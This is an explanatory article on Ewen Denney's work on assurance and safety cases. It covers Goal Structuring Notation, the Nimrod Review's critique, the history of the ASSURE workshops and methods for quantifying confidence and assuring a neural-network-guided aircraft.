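# Ewen Denney and the ASSURE workshops on assurance cases

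## Assurance cases and Denney's place in the field

Ewen Denney is a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He studies assurance cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Regulators in several industries want to see a safety case before a company runs an oil platform, sells a drug pump or flies a drone beyond its pilot's view. In 2013 Denney co-founded ASSURE, a series of workshops on assurance cases for systems that depend on software. He has done much of his work on assurance cases with Ganesh Pai, a colleague at Ames, and some with Ibrahim Habli of the University of York.

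### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare an assurance case to a case in court. A jury has good reason to doubt a prosecutor's reasoning if there are no witnesses or fingerprints to support it, and it cannot tell how fingerprints relate to the defendant unless someone explains the connection. An assurance case likewise needs a claim (a statement that is either true or false), evidence (test results, analyses, logs) and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. It also needs context, because a pump that is safe in an intensive care unit, with a nurse nearby, may not be safe at home.

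Engineers can write all this as ordinary prose, and for decades they did. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial safety cases at York in the 1990s. In *Safety Case Development*, they report that the documents often contained a convincing argument, but they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find it. To fix this, they drew the argument as a diagram, and the notation for these diagrams became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now publishes the definition of GSN, most recently in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

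Weinstock and Goodenough used GSN on an imaginary infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The pump has a battery so that the patient can walk to the bathroom, and one way it can do harm is by going dead. A shortened and relabelled version of their argument about that hazard looks like this:

| Label | Element and shape | Content | Place in the argument |
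|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The pump is safe for use on patients | Top claim |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked A) | The pump cannot catch a doctor's wrong prescription | Attached to G1 |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue over each hazard in turn | Under G1 |
| C1 | Context (rounded box) | The list of hazards: too much drug, too little drug, and so on | Attached to S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The design adequately mitigates the hazard of a dead battery | Under S1 |
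| G3 | Goal | Alarms start 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out | Under G2 |
| G4 | Goal | Ten minutes is enough time for a caregiver to plug the pump in | Under G2 |
| G5 | Goal | Caregivers can hear and recognise the alarm on this ward | Under G2 |
| G6 | Goal | The software estimates remaining battery life accurately enough | Under G3 |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | Test results in which the first warning falls inside that window | Under G3 |

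Solid-headed arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context and assumptions. GSN also has a justification element, an oval marked J, in which an author explains why a goal or strategy is reasonable. An author who has not yet argued a goal marks it with a hollow diamond. In this example, G6 and the goals for all the other hazards would carry one.

G4 and G5 matter because a pump could meet its ten-minute requirement exactly and still harm someone if the nurse was at the far end of the ward or other machines were beeping louder. Weinstock and Goodenough conclude that a case that starts from hazards is more convincing than one that only shows requirements are met, since a requirement alone doesn't record the danger it is meant to prevent.

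Suppose an engineer discovers that every test behind Sn1 used a new battery. Old batteries lose power faster, so the results no longer show when the alarm will sound on a well-used pump, and the manufacturer withdraws them. Only G6 is left to support G3. Under SCSC's rules, the links beneath a goal form one indivisible inference. The author asserted that the tests and the software analysis together establish G3, not that the analysis alone does, so G3 is open again. G2 needed G3, and G1 needed G2, so the claim that the pump is safe has also lost its support, while G4 and G5 are unaffected. The pump may still be safe, but the manufacturer has lost its stated reason for saying so. The diagram shows where the gap is and what would fill it: new tests on a mixture of old and new batteries, under different electrical loads.

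Read less strictly, the argument might reasonably leave a reviewer with some confidence in G3. Weinstock and Goodenough also point out that independent lines of support make a claim sturdier, since a defect in one leaves the others intact. The core notation contains no numbers, so the reviewer has to judge how much confidence remains, though Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a way to measure it in 2011. The other limit, which SCSC states bluntly, is that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

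### From British reactors to American regulators

The practice of making safety cases is older than the notation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in British nuclear regulation to 1965. Accidents then led other industries to adopt it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

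Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster reported in 1990 and recommended safety cases for offshore installations. Barrell (1992) records the British authorities' commitment to new regulations requiring operators to prepare them. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) explains the appeal of safety cases over prescriptive regulation. (Bloomfield and Bishop both worked at Adelard, a London consultancy that developed its own safety case methods alongside York's.) Under prescriptive regulation, an operator who carries out the listed actions has met its legal duty, and if an accident follows, the blame falls on whoever wrote the list. The list also reflects the best practice from when it was written, so it suits industries with changing technology poorly. A regulator who requires a safety case sets the goal and leaves the operator to argue that its design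 meets it.

The Ministry of Defence adopted the idea in two standards, Def Stan 00-55 for software and Def Stan 00-56 for whole systems. In *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, Denney (2024) dates this to 2004, the year of a new edition of 00-56. But Bloomfield and Bishop find an explicit requirement for a software safety case in the 1997 edition of 00-55, and call it the first in any standard.

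American regulators took up assurance cases later and more selectively. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started with infusion pumps, which had 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls between 2005 and 2009, according to slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2012). The FDA had been talking to Weinstock and Goodenough's institute about assurance cases since 2005 or 2006. It had issued draft guidance by 2010, according to the timeline in Weinstock's *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (2011). *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites 2014 guidance that pump makers should submit a safety case for approval. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, describe the FDA's position as a strong recommendation, which is weaker than the offshore rule. Denney's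 slides also list the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for waste disposal, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for unmanned aircraft.

### Why software was hard to fit in

Valves wear out, and engineers can measure how often valves of a given type fail. Software instead fails when some combination of inputs reaches a mistake that was in the design all along, so failure rates from other programs are little help in predicting how often a given program will fail.

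Testing can establish a program's reliability only up to a point. If a program fails once in every 10,000 uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 1 per cent when n is about 46,000. For a program that fails once in a billion uses, n has to be about 4.6 billion. Bloomfield and Bishop put the practical limit of testing at around one failure in 10,000, citing 1993 work by Butler and Finelli at NASA and by Littlewood and Strigini. Even that figure does not account for doubt about the assumptions, such as whether the test inputs resemble real use.

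Regulators had mostly fallen back on checking whether the manufacturer followed the approved steps. Weinstock and Goodenough call such evidence indirect because it shows how people built the product but not how it behaves. Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan for what a safety case should show instead is "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

The Ministry of Defence's 1989 draft of Def Stan 00-55 called for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, along with statistical testing. After industry objected, the 1997 edition let suppliers combine proof, testing and other evidence in an argument with several independent "legs", with a stated preference for direct evidence over indirect.

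A proof, however, concerns a mathematical model of the program, and somebody still has to argue that the model matches the machine and that the proof tool works. In *Assurance Cases for Proofs as Evidence*, Chaki, Gurfinkel and colleagues present a reusable argument that lists such threats to a proof's validity. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on software certification, and Denney was one of the two editors.

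### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had been signed off the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is among the most damaging critiques of safety cases. In passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod safety case cost more than £400,000 over nearly four years and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

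Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, went over the details again in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry had outsourced the whole safety case to the manufacturer. Nobody at the aircraft's home base was involved, and very few there knew it existed. Forty per cent of the risks were still open or badly mitigated at sign-off, including the one that killed the crew. Haddon-Cave argued more broadly that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling, because the people writing them argued that a platform was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe.

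GSN is open to the same abuse. An author who writes "the pump is safe" in the top box and then looks for support has chosen the conclusion before looking for the evidence. Haddon-Cave warned of this, and of charts yards long whose complexity gives false comfort. He also quoted a warning from Habli and Tim Kelly, the York researcher most closely associated with GSN, that a graphical argument can create an "illusion of truth."

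Defenders can argue that Nimrod's safety case was bad but that this doesn't prove the method is. Haddon-Cave agreed, and called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But Nimrod was not an isolated case. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard about bureaucratic documents, hired authors and audits that only followed paper trails. Habli and colleagues reviewed the research and found poor evidence for the value of safety cases, with success stories that amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because their effect is so hard to measure.

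Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. His list of failings survived in the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for British military aircraft, which has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that draws on Nimrod. SCSC has added symbols to GSN that let a reviewer attach a counter-argument or contrary evidence to any box.

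### Denney, Pai and Habli

Denney came to safety cases from formal methods. Denney's NASA home page, *Ewen Denney*, from about 2008, describes a research scientist in the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames who worked on program synthesis, the automatic construction of code from a high-level specification. These code generators are very complicated, and Denney did not want anyone to have to trust them, so the generator produces logical annotations along with the code. Another tool turns the annotations into mathematical statements, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, the code obeys a given safety policy, such as never reading past the end of an array.

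The earliest safety case papers on the same page are two from 2008, written with Nurlida Basir and Bernd Fischer, on building safety cases from the information that this kind of verification produces. The move from verification to safety cases makes sense given the trouble with Def Stan 00-55, because a proof about array bounds is strong evidence for a narrow claim, and connecting that claim to the safety of an aircraft requires an argument.

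Denney has worked at Ames through contractors. Denney and Pai presented *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* (2017) at a technology day held by one of these contractors, SGT. NASA's later article *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* gives their employer as KBR Wyle Services. KBR's *Technical Fellows* lists Denney for safety and mission assurance and for formal foundations, and Pai for safety assurance with an emphasis on new kinds of aviation.

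At Ames, Denney and Pai worked with aircraft that needed permission to fly, an opportunity few academics in the field have. In 2013 a NASA earth science mission wanted to fly an unmanned aircraft off the coast of Alaska, using air defence radar to keep it clear of other traffic, and the FAA required a safety case. Denney and Pai describe the result as the first civil safety case to win approval. Denney told NASA that safety cases had turned out to be "a lot of work" to write, which pushed him and Pai towards automation. They built AdvoCATE, software for writing and maintaining safety cases.

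York brought the notation and a long tradition of thinking about arguments. Habli, whom SCSC credits as a contributor to the GSN standard, has been one of the more candid critics within the field. In their survey, Habli and colleagues cite Denney's papers under four headings (processes, model-based arguments, automation and confidence) and conclude that two decades of such research have produced no new theoretical understanding of safety cases.

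Denney thinks some of the criticism is unfair, particularly the perception that people get a safety case approved "and then forget about it", though Nimrod gives that perception some basis. His remedy, similar to Haddon-Cave's, is for engineers to keep updating the safety case as they learn more about the hazards. Denney acknowledges that he and Pai have written safety cases but never evaluated one for approval, and he told NASA that they would need insight from the people who make those decisions.

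## The ASSURE workshops from 2013 to 2026

Denney began running ASSURE with Pai and Habli in 2013, and regulators came to it as speakers and reviewers. The workshop lasts a day at most and relies on a larger conference for its rooms, registration and publisher. Three conferences have hosted it: the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE) and SAFECOMP, which covers computer safety.

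| Date | Host | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2013 | ICSE | Denney, Habli, Kelly, Knight, Pai |
| 5 November 2014 | ISSRE | Denney, Habli, Pai |
| 22 September 2015 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Pai |
| 20 September 2016 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Pai |
| 12 September 2017 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Pai, Taguchi |
| 18 September 2018 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Hawkins, Pai |
| 10 September 2019 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Pai, Sljivo |
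| 19 September 2023 | SAFECOMP | Denney, Habli, Pai |
| 28 October 2024 | ISSRE | Denney opened the day, Yoshiki Kinoshita closed it |
| 21 October 2025 | ISSRE | Shuji Kinoshita and Sljivo chaired sessions |

### Treating arguments like software

Pai (2012), in *ASSURE 2013 Call for Papers*, invited safety engineers to San Francisco in May 2013 and named five chairs: Denney, Habli, Pai, Tim Kelly of York and John Knight of the University of Virginia.

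According to ASSURE's *1st International Workshop on Assurance Cases for Software-intensive Systems* (2013), the chairs wanted engineers to use assurance cases to argue about software, and to treat the cases themselves like software. A large argument has some of the same problems as a large program. Several people edit it, they copy parts of it between projects, and a change in one part undoes something in another. Programmers have tools for these problems. The idea suited Denney, who had come to safety cases from writing programs that write other programs.

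IEEE's *2013 1st International Workshop on Assurance Cases for Software-Intensive Systems* contains eight papers. Weinstock, Goodenough and Ari Klein proposed a way to measure confidence in an assurance case. Zarrin Langari and Tom Maibaum reviewed the challenges facing safety cases. Others built cases for medical devices and for rebreathers, which recycle a diver's breath.

*1st international workshop on assurance cases for software-intensive systems* (Denney, Pai and colleagues, 2013) is a two-page summary of the workshop for the main conference. Neither Denney nor Pai wrote any of the eight workshop papers, and the programmes for 2014 to 2018 and 2023 to 2025 list no papers by either of them. They published their own methods elsewhere and used ASSURE to bring other people's work together.

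### Finding a host and running the day

In 2014 ASSURE moved to ISSRE in Naples, and Kelly and Knight went from organising the workshop to sitting on its programme committee. The stated aims changed with the host conference. In 2013 the organisers had wanted to borrow techniques from software engineering. NASA's *ASSURE 2014* (2014) replaces that goal with one about how assurance cases relate to software reliability engineering. In 2015 the workshop was at SAFECOMP in Delft, and NASA's *ASSURE 2015* (2015) changes software reliability engineering to "dependability techniques" in that goal. ASSURE stayed at SAFECOMP until 2019.

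Most of the organising was routine academic work, such as writing the call for papers, recruiting a committee and inviting a speaker. The organisers extended the paper deadline every year from 2015 to 2018 and again from 2023 to 2025. Anyone who submitted a paper about a tool had to demonstrate it live, with "no screenshots".

In 2015, at least three committee members were to review each paper in the twelve days between the final deadline and the date for notifying authors. The 2017 schedule allowed a week. Reviewers could turn away a weak paper in that time but could hardly check a method on a real system, so an ASSURE paper is better evidence of what people in the field were working on than of whether their methods worked.

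The committees included people from outside universities. Roger Rivett of Jaguar Land Rover served on each one from 2013 to 2017, and Volvo had a member in the first two years. Paul Jones of the FDA joined in 2014. By 2017, members also came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Space Agency, according to NASA's *Assure 2017* (2017). Adelard, which sells assurance case software, was represented from the beginning.

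Regulators gave talks and reviewed other people's ideas, but they seldom wrote papers. None of the 24 papers in the proceedings for 2013, 2024 and 2025 has an author who worked for a regulator. Regulators weren't publishing accounts of their own decisions, which may partly explain why Denney, after seven years of inviting them, told NASA that he still lacked insight into how they evaluate a safety case.

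### What people argued about

The 2014 workshop ended with a panel on the role of formalism and automation in writing and reviewing assurance cases. The panellists included Knight and Lorenzo Strigini, whose work with Littlewood on the limits of testing had helped to identify the problem that assurance cases were meant to solve. The other two were Kenji Taguchi, a Japanese researcher, and David Higham, who ran functional safety at Delphi Diesel Systems and had given that morning's keynote on cars.

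If the infusion pump's argument were written in formal logic, a computer could reopen the alarm claim as soon as the manufacturer withdrew the battery tests, but it could not detect that the tests had used only new batteries. A tool that generates arguments quickly can also produce more of the very long charts that Haddon-Cave criticised.

In 2015 Victor Bandur and John McDermid gave GSN a formal logical interpretation, meant to help reviewers. Pippa Moore of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a regulator, gave that year's keynote, "Do We Really Want To Start From Here?" She also joined the closing panel, on what argumentation contributes to certification and risk management. In 2016 Clive Tomsett of Cerner, a health IT company, gave a keynote called "Rhetoric or Rigor", according to NASA's *ASSURE 2016* (2016). Judging by their titles, the keynotes were blunter than most of the papers.

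According to NASA's *ASSURE 2018* (2018), Mike Maksimov's group at the University of Toronto presented a survey of two decades of assurance case tools at that year's workshop, and the day ended with a panel called "What are Assurance Case Tools For?"

From 2017 the organisers also asked for empirical assessments of where assurance cases are applicable, which Habli and colleagues had complained were missing from the research. Yet judging by their titles, none of the papers in the 2017, 2018 or 2023 programmes tested whether assurance cases make systems safer, which is expensive to do.

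Machine learning gradually became a topic of the workshops. The 2013 call for papers put "adaptive and autonomous systems" at the end of a list of emerging technologies, after cloud and mobile computing, and the 2016 call added self-driving cars. In 2017, Simon Burton of Bosch gave the keynote on making a safety case for machine learning in highly automated driving. The next year, Fuyuki Ishikawa and Yutaka Matsuno presented a paper on handling the uncertainty of machine learning in the argument itself. *ASSURE 2019* (Pai, 2019) was the first call to name AI-based systems.

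Conventional software arguments don't fit machine learning well. Nobody writes down the rule a neural network uses to recognise a pedestrian, so an engineer can't check the code against a requirement line by line.

### A joint programme with SASSUR

After the seventh edition in 2019, ASSURE did not meet again until 2023. The gap covers the pandemic, but the organisers gave no reason for it. The 2023 workshop, at SAFECOMP in Toulouse, shared a programme with SASSUR, a workshop on "next generation" assurance for critical systems.

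ASSURE and SASSUR had always been close. Ruiz, Kelly and de la Vara (2013) introduced that year's SASSUR, so Kelly was organising both series at once, and Habli was on SASSUR's committee. From 2016 to 2018 the two were separate workshops at the same conference. SASSUR's stated interests are analysing, reusing and combining assurance arguments and evidence, with some emphasis on making certification cheaper (SASSUR, 2026), and much of this would also fit an ASSURE call for papers.

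NASA's *ASSURE 2023* (2023) lists seven ordinary papers for the joint day, fewer than ASSURE had usually had on its own. The day also had an invited talk and two keynotes. Philippa Ryan Conmy of York, who had co-written a paper for the first workshop, opened with "Safety Cases: in Theory and Reality". Anthony DiVenti closed with NASA's plan to use assurance cases across its space missions.

### What Denney and Pai gave NASA's framework

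NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, where DiVenti worked, wanted to move away from judging missions by their compliance with long lists of requirements. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, set out how the replacement should work:

1. The part of NASA that is buying the system or service decides how much risk it will accept. It might say that the probability of losing the crew must be below 1 in 250. The mission must also be as safe as reasonably practicable, so meeting the number is not enough if a safer design was feasible.
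2. The supplier, which may be a company or another part of NASA, plans how to stay within those limits and proposes what it will demonstrate at each review.
3. The supplier writes an assurance case and keeps developing it as the project proceeds.
4. At each review the buyer judges the case and decides whether to accept the risk and let the project continue.

Dezfuli and colleagues say they require an argument because NASA can't check a figure like 1 in 250 by flying the mission repeatedly. Similarly, a software company can't confirm a very low failure rate by testing alone.

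Denney and Pai had some documented influence on an earlier stage of this work. DiVenti (2022), in *OSMA’s Emerging Digital “Assurance Case” Framework*, thanks them along with 15 other people. A slide of "shaping concepts" quotes the 2020 NASA article about them, alongside a NASA handbook, a York introduction to assurance cases and Wikipedia. DiVenti repeats Denney's remark that a safety case should be an active document, with "document" changed to "framework", above a diagram of a case growing from early planning into operation.

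The same slide repeats the article's observation that GSN arguments are closely related to objectives hierarchies. These are trees that the safety office uses to break a broad aim, such as "the system performs as planned", into narrower ones. The 2020 article also showed part of the office's software hierarchy redrawn in GSN and tailored to NASA's BioSentinel project.

Crediting Denney and Pai with the framework would go too far. The handbook on DiVenti's slide dates from 2011 and already describes extending safety cases to properties other than safety. Neither man is among the five authors or twelve reviewers of the 2025 guidance, which cites York for GSN. The guidance covers only space flight, and its authors had not evaluated whether it suits aeronautics, where Denney and Pai had done most of their work.

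ASSURE's part was smaller still, since DiVenti had been presenting the framework for at least a year before the Toulouse keynote. The workshop may have helped less visibly through Martin Feather of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Feather wrote for the first ASSURE, sat on four of its later committees and co-wrote *NASA’s Safety, Reliability, and Mission Assurance Digital Future* (2023) with DiVenti, Forsbacka and colleagues. That shows the two groups knew each other, but not that any particular idea passed between them.

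### Dropping "cases" from the name

In 2024 the International Workshop on Assurance Cases for Software-intensive Systems dropped the word "Cases" from its name. The organisers explained on the ASSURE (2024) website that they were widening the scope to deal with a decade of new technology, including deep neural networks and large language models. They wrote that companies had already put some of it into safety-critical transport, "sometimes with catastrophic consequences".

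Every earlier workshop goal had been about assurance cases. The ASSURE (2024) call lists them as one example of an assurance technique, and their "use and applicability" is its last topic. The organisers also asked whether existing standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment still apply to autonomous systems. They barred authors from using language models to write their papers, unless the generated text was part of the research.

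By 2024, when ASSURE was held in Tsukuba, Japan, people who had never drawn a GSN diagram could submit papers. The programme began with two talks on standards. Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University gave the international definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Jean Cross of the University of New South Wales then explained that engineers can assure dependability through an assurance case, or through analysis, prediction and testing during development.

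Two of the four main sessions covered AI and machine learning, with papers on subjects from military ground vehicles to the robustness of language models. IEEE (2024) published twelve ASSURE papers, the most for any edition with a surviving programme.

The move back to ISSRE may have been connected with the new scope. SafeComp (2024) had SASSUR and WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering, so a broader ASSURE would have competed with both for papers. The organisers did not give this as a reason.

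### Denney steps back

In Tsukuba, Denney gave the opening remarks, chaired the first session and had three minutes to demonstrate AdvoCATE in a round of six tool demonstrations. Pai chaired the first AI session.

A year later, in São Paulo, Denney was not on the morning programme published by ASSURE (2025). Shuji Kinoshita of the University of Nagasaki chaired the first session and Irfan Sljivo the second. Sljivo had presented a paper at ASSURE in 2016 and helped organise the 2019 edition from Mälardalen University in Sweden, and by 2023 he was working with Denney and Pai at Ames.

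The order of names on the ASSURE (2025) committee page also suggests a handover. Kinoshita, Matsuno, Ryan and Sljivo come first, in alphabetical order. Denney, Pai and Habli follow, out of order, and the remaining names are alphabetical again, starting with Bloomfield. Most likely, the first four were the organisers, the three founders were advisers and the rest reviewed papers. So Denney was still involved but probably no longer in charge.

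The tenth edition was small, and IEEE (2025) published four papers from it, two of them about AI. The organisers postponed the submission deadline three times, according to ASSURE (2025). Matsuno gave the invited talk, on more than 15 years of promoting assurance cases in Japan and on using them to help companies that develop self-driving vehicles reach agreement with other parties.

ASSURE does not seem to have met in 2026. ISSRE's *Call for Workshop Papers* lists five confirmed workshops for that year's conference, and ASSURE is not among them. Four had run alongside ASSURE in São Paulo, and the fifth, on conversational agents, is new. The application process is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because under ISSRE's *Call for Workshop Proposals*, well-organised and well-attended workshops from earlier years were approved in advance, and their organisers only needed to tell the conference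 that they were returning.

SASSUR went ahead at SAFECOMP with its thirteenth edition (SafeComp, 2026), but ASSURE does not appear to have rejoined it. No notice of an eleventh ASSURE has surfaced elsewhere. The series may still return, as it did in 2023 after missing three years.

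## From measuring confidence to updating safety cases in operation

A GSN diagram lays out the reasons for believing a claim, but a regulator still has to decide how strongly to believe it. In 2011, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* that engineers calculate this confidence.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

Their example came from an experimental unmanned aircraft at Ames. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The evidence consisted of failure data for the probe that senses the air, wind tunnel results on the probe's calibration, a review of the formula by the aircraft's designers, and a proof that the code matched its specification. Some of this evidence comes with numbers and some of it is expert opinion. The method puts both on one scale:

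1. The engineer lists everything that could make the claim doubtful, including doubts about the argument itself, such as whether a sub-claim is missing.
2. Each source of doubt becomes a node in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one thing depends on the probabilities of others. A node has five states, from "very low" confidence (0 to 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 to 1).
3. The engineer gives each bottom node a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1. A 90 per cent confidence level from the wind tunnel statistics becomes a curve centred on 0.9. So does an expert's very high confidence in the proof.
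4. Each higher node gets a curve centred on the weighted average of the nodes that feed it. Confidence in the computation, for instance, is the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof, with equal weights.
5. Software works out the result for the top claim, which helps the regulator decide whether to accept the argument.

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at another NASA centre, Langley, examined this method and eleven others in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and published an article under the same title in 2017. They reproduced the autopilot example but found that nobody had tested the method empirically. They also found a counterexample in which the calculation hides missing or contrary evidence.

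Averaging could hide a serious flaw in an argument. Suppose the proof stays at 0.9 but the designers discover that the formula in the specification is wrong, so confidence in the specification drops to 0. Code that correctly implements a wrong formula gives a wrong angle, yet the average is 0.45, or "medium". The problem is worse in larger arguments. With 20 equally weighted hazards, 19 at 0.9 and one at 0 because nobody has dealt with it, the average is 0.855, or "very high".

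Denney and colleagues had called their work preliminary and meant the numbers to supplement the argument. But they also said that Bayesian networks would ensure rigour. Graydon and Holloway answered that neither sound mathematics nor one example with a plausible result shows that the engineer's weights and inputs are sound. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such a number to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

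No direct reply from Denney, Pai or Habli has surfaced. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) came closest when they conceded, in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, that earlier methods, including the 2011 one, rely on subjective data and are therefore hard to validate objectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and John Rushby expect the criticism not to apply to Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and judging assurance cases. It also reports that practitioners remain sceptical about putting numbers on confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) have since given a fuller account of Assurance 2.0's calculations in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

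### The dynamic safety case

Any measure of confidence in a safety case goes out of date, because the case depends on a particular design, a list of hazards and estimates of risk, all of which can change once the system is in use. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli illustrates the problem with two copies of the same pages from a Boeing 757 checklist, one clean and one covered in pilots' handwritten notes. A safety case written from the clean copy would not describe how pilots actually operated the aircraft.

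Denney, Habli and Pai proposed a remedy in 2015, in a four-page paper called *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. It ties the safety case to operating data through a repeating cycle, which Habli sets out in four steps. Take a drone whose safety case assumes that there are few other aircraft nearby:

1. **Identify.** Engineers look for gaps in their knowledge that weaken the argument, and tie each gap to something they can measure. Here the gap is uncertainty about other aircraft, and the measurable quantity is traffic density.
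2. **Monitor.** The operator collects values of that quantity over a stated period, along with maintenance records and incident reports.
3. **Analyse.** Software compares the values with a threshold and updates confidence in the claims that depend on them, perhaps by Bayesian reasoning.
4. **Respond.** A rule written in advance changes the argument or gives an engineer a task. The operator may also have to change the system.

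Habli gives two sample rules. Under the first, the software removes every part of the argument that relied on the assumption of light traffic if traffic density reaches the limit. The claims above those parts then lose their support, as the infusion pump's alarm claim did when the manufacturer withdrew the battery tests. Under the second, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence for a claim if confidence in that claim falls below a set number.

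Unlike the traffic rule, which needs only a sensor and a threshold, the confidence rule needs a trustworthy confidence figure. The 2015 paper relied on the 2011 method to supply it. If an average hides a failed branch of the argument, confidence does not drop below the limit and the engineer does not get the task.

Much of the cycle was still undeveloped. In his slides, Habli asks how to choose the most important gaps and whether restructuring arguments needs a new theory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the three men with coining the term "dynamic safety case", but faults the early research for not explaining how to define the monitors, connect a violation to the safety case or respond to it. This criticism is fair about the monitors but a little harsh about the response step, given the two rules.

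### Measuring the aircraft instead of the argument

Denney and Pai's next project, with Erfan Asaadi, took its numbers from the behaviour of the system itself, an unmanned aircraft that steered itself along a runway. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the project. A camera on the wing sent images to a neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimated the cross-track error, the distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, and a conventional controller used this estimate to steer.

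In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, first presented in 2019, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) tried to predict how wrong the network would be on each image. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new input from the values of similar inputs. Its uncertainty estimate grows as the new input becomes less like the old ones.

All the images came from a flight simulator. The network had been trained on images of clear weather at noon. Asaadi and colleagues ran it on 5,600 images of clear and overcast weather at noon and used 600 of them to train the Gaussian process. They then tested the process on unused images from the same conditions, on images of fog at noon and on images of clear weather at 6 pm.

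In the familiar conditions, 68 per cent of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 per cent within two, compared with 68 and 95 per cent for a perfectly calibrated bell curve. The stated uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and at 6 pm, as it should in unfamiliar conditions. But it was also high for the first 350 or so images of one run in clear weather at noon, and some of the errors there fell outside the predicted range. Asaadi and colleagues suspected that the 600 training images had included too few examples of those conditions.

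An aircraft can drift off course even if its neural network is accurate, so Asaadi and colleagues measured the whole system in their 2020 paper. Their assurance measure was the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the centreline, a limit that came from professional pilots. They computed it with a dynamic Bayesian network, which carries probabilities forward from one moment to the next. The model combined the neural network's estimates with the aircraft's previous position, a check for abnormal images and a second, simpler analysis of the image by 280 decision trees. It also forecast about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the two-metre line. If the probability of being outside that line reached 30 per cent, the claim of safe taxiing no longer held.

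They compared the model with the neural network alone, using two versions of the network that their industrial partners had trained in different light and weather:

| Network and test conditions | Safe positions recognised by network | Safe positions recognised by model | Violations recognised by network | Violations recognised by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
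| First network, clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| First network, overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 98% | 20% | 80% |

At 12:15 pm under cloud, the second network almost never detected that the aircraft had strayed. The model caught 99 per cent of those violations but raised false alarms for one safe position in five. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second system read the images, since the paper does not separate the decision trees' contribution from the rest. The tests covered only constant-speed taxiing in a simulator.

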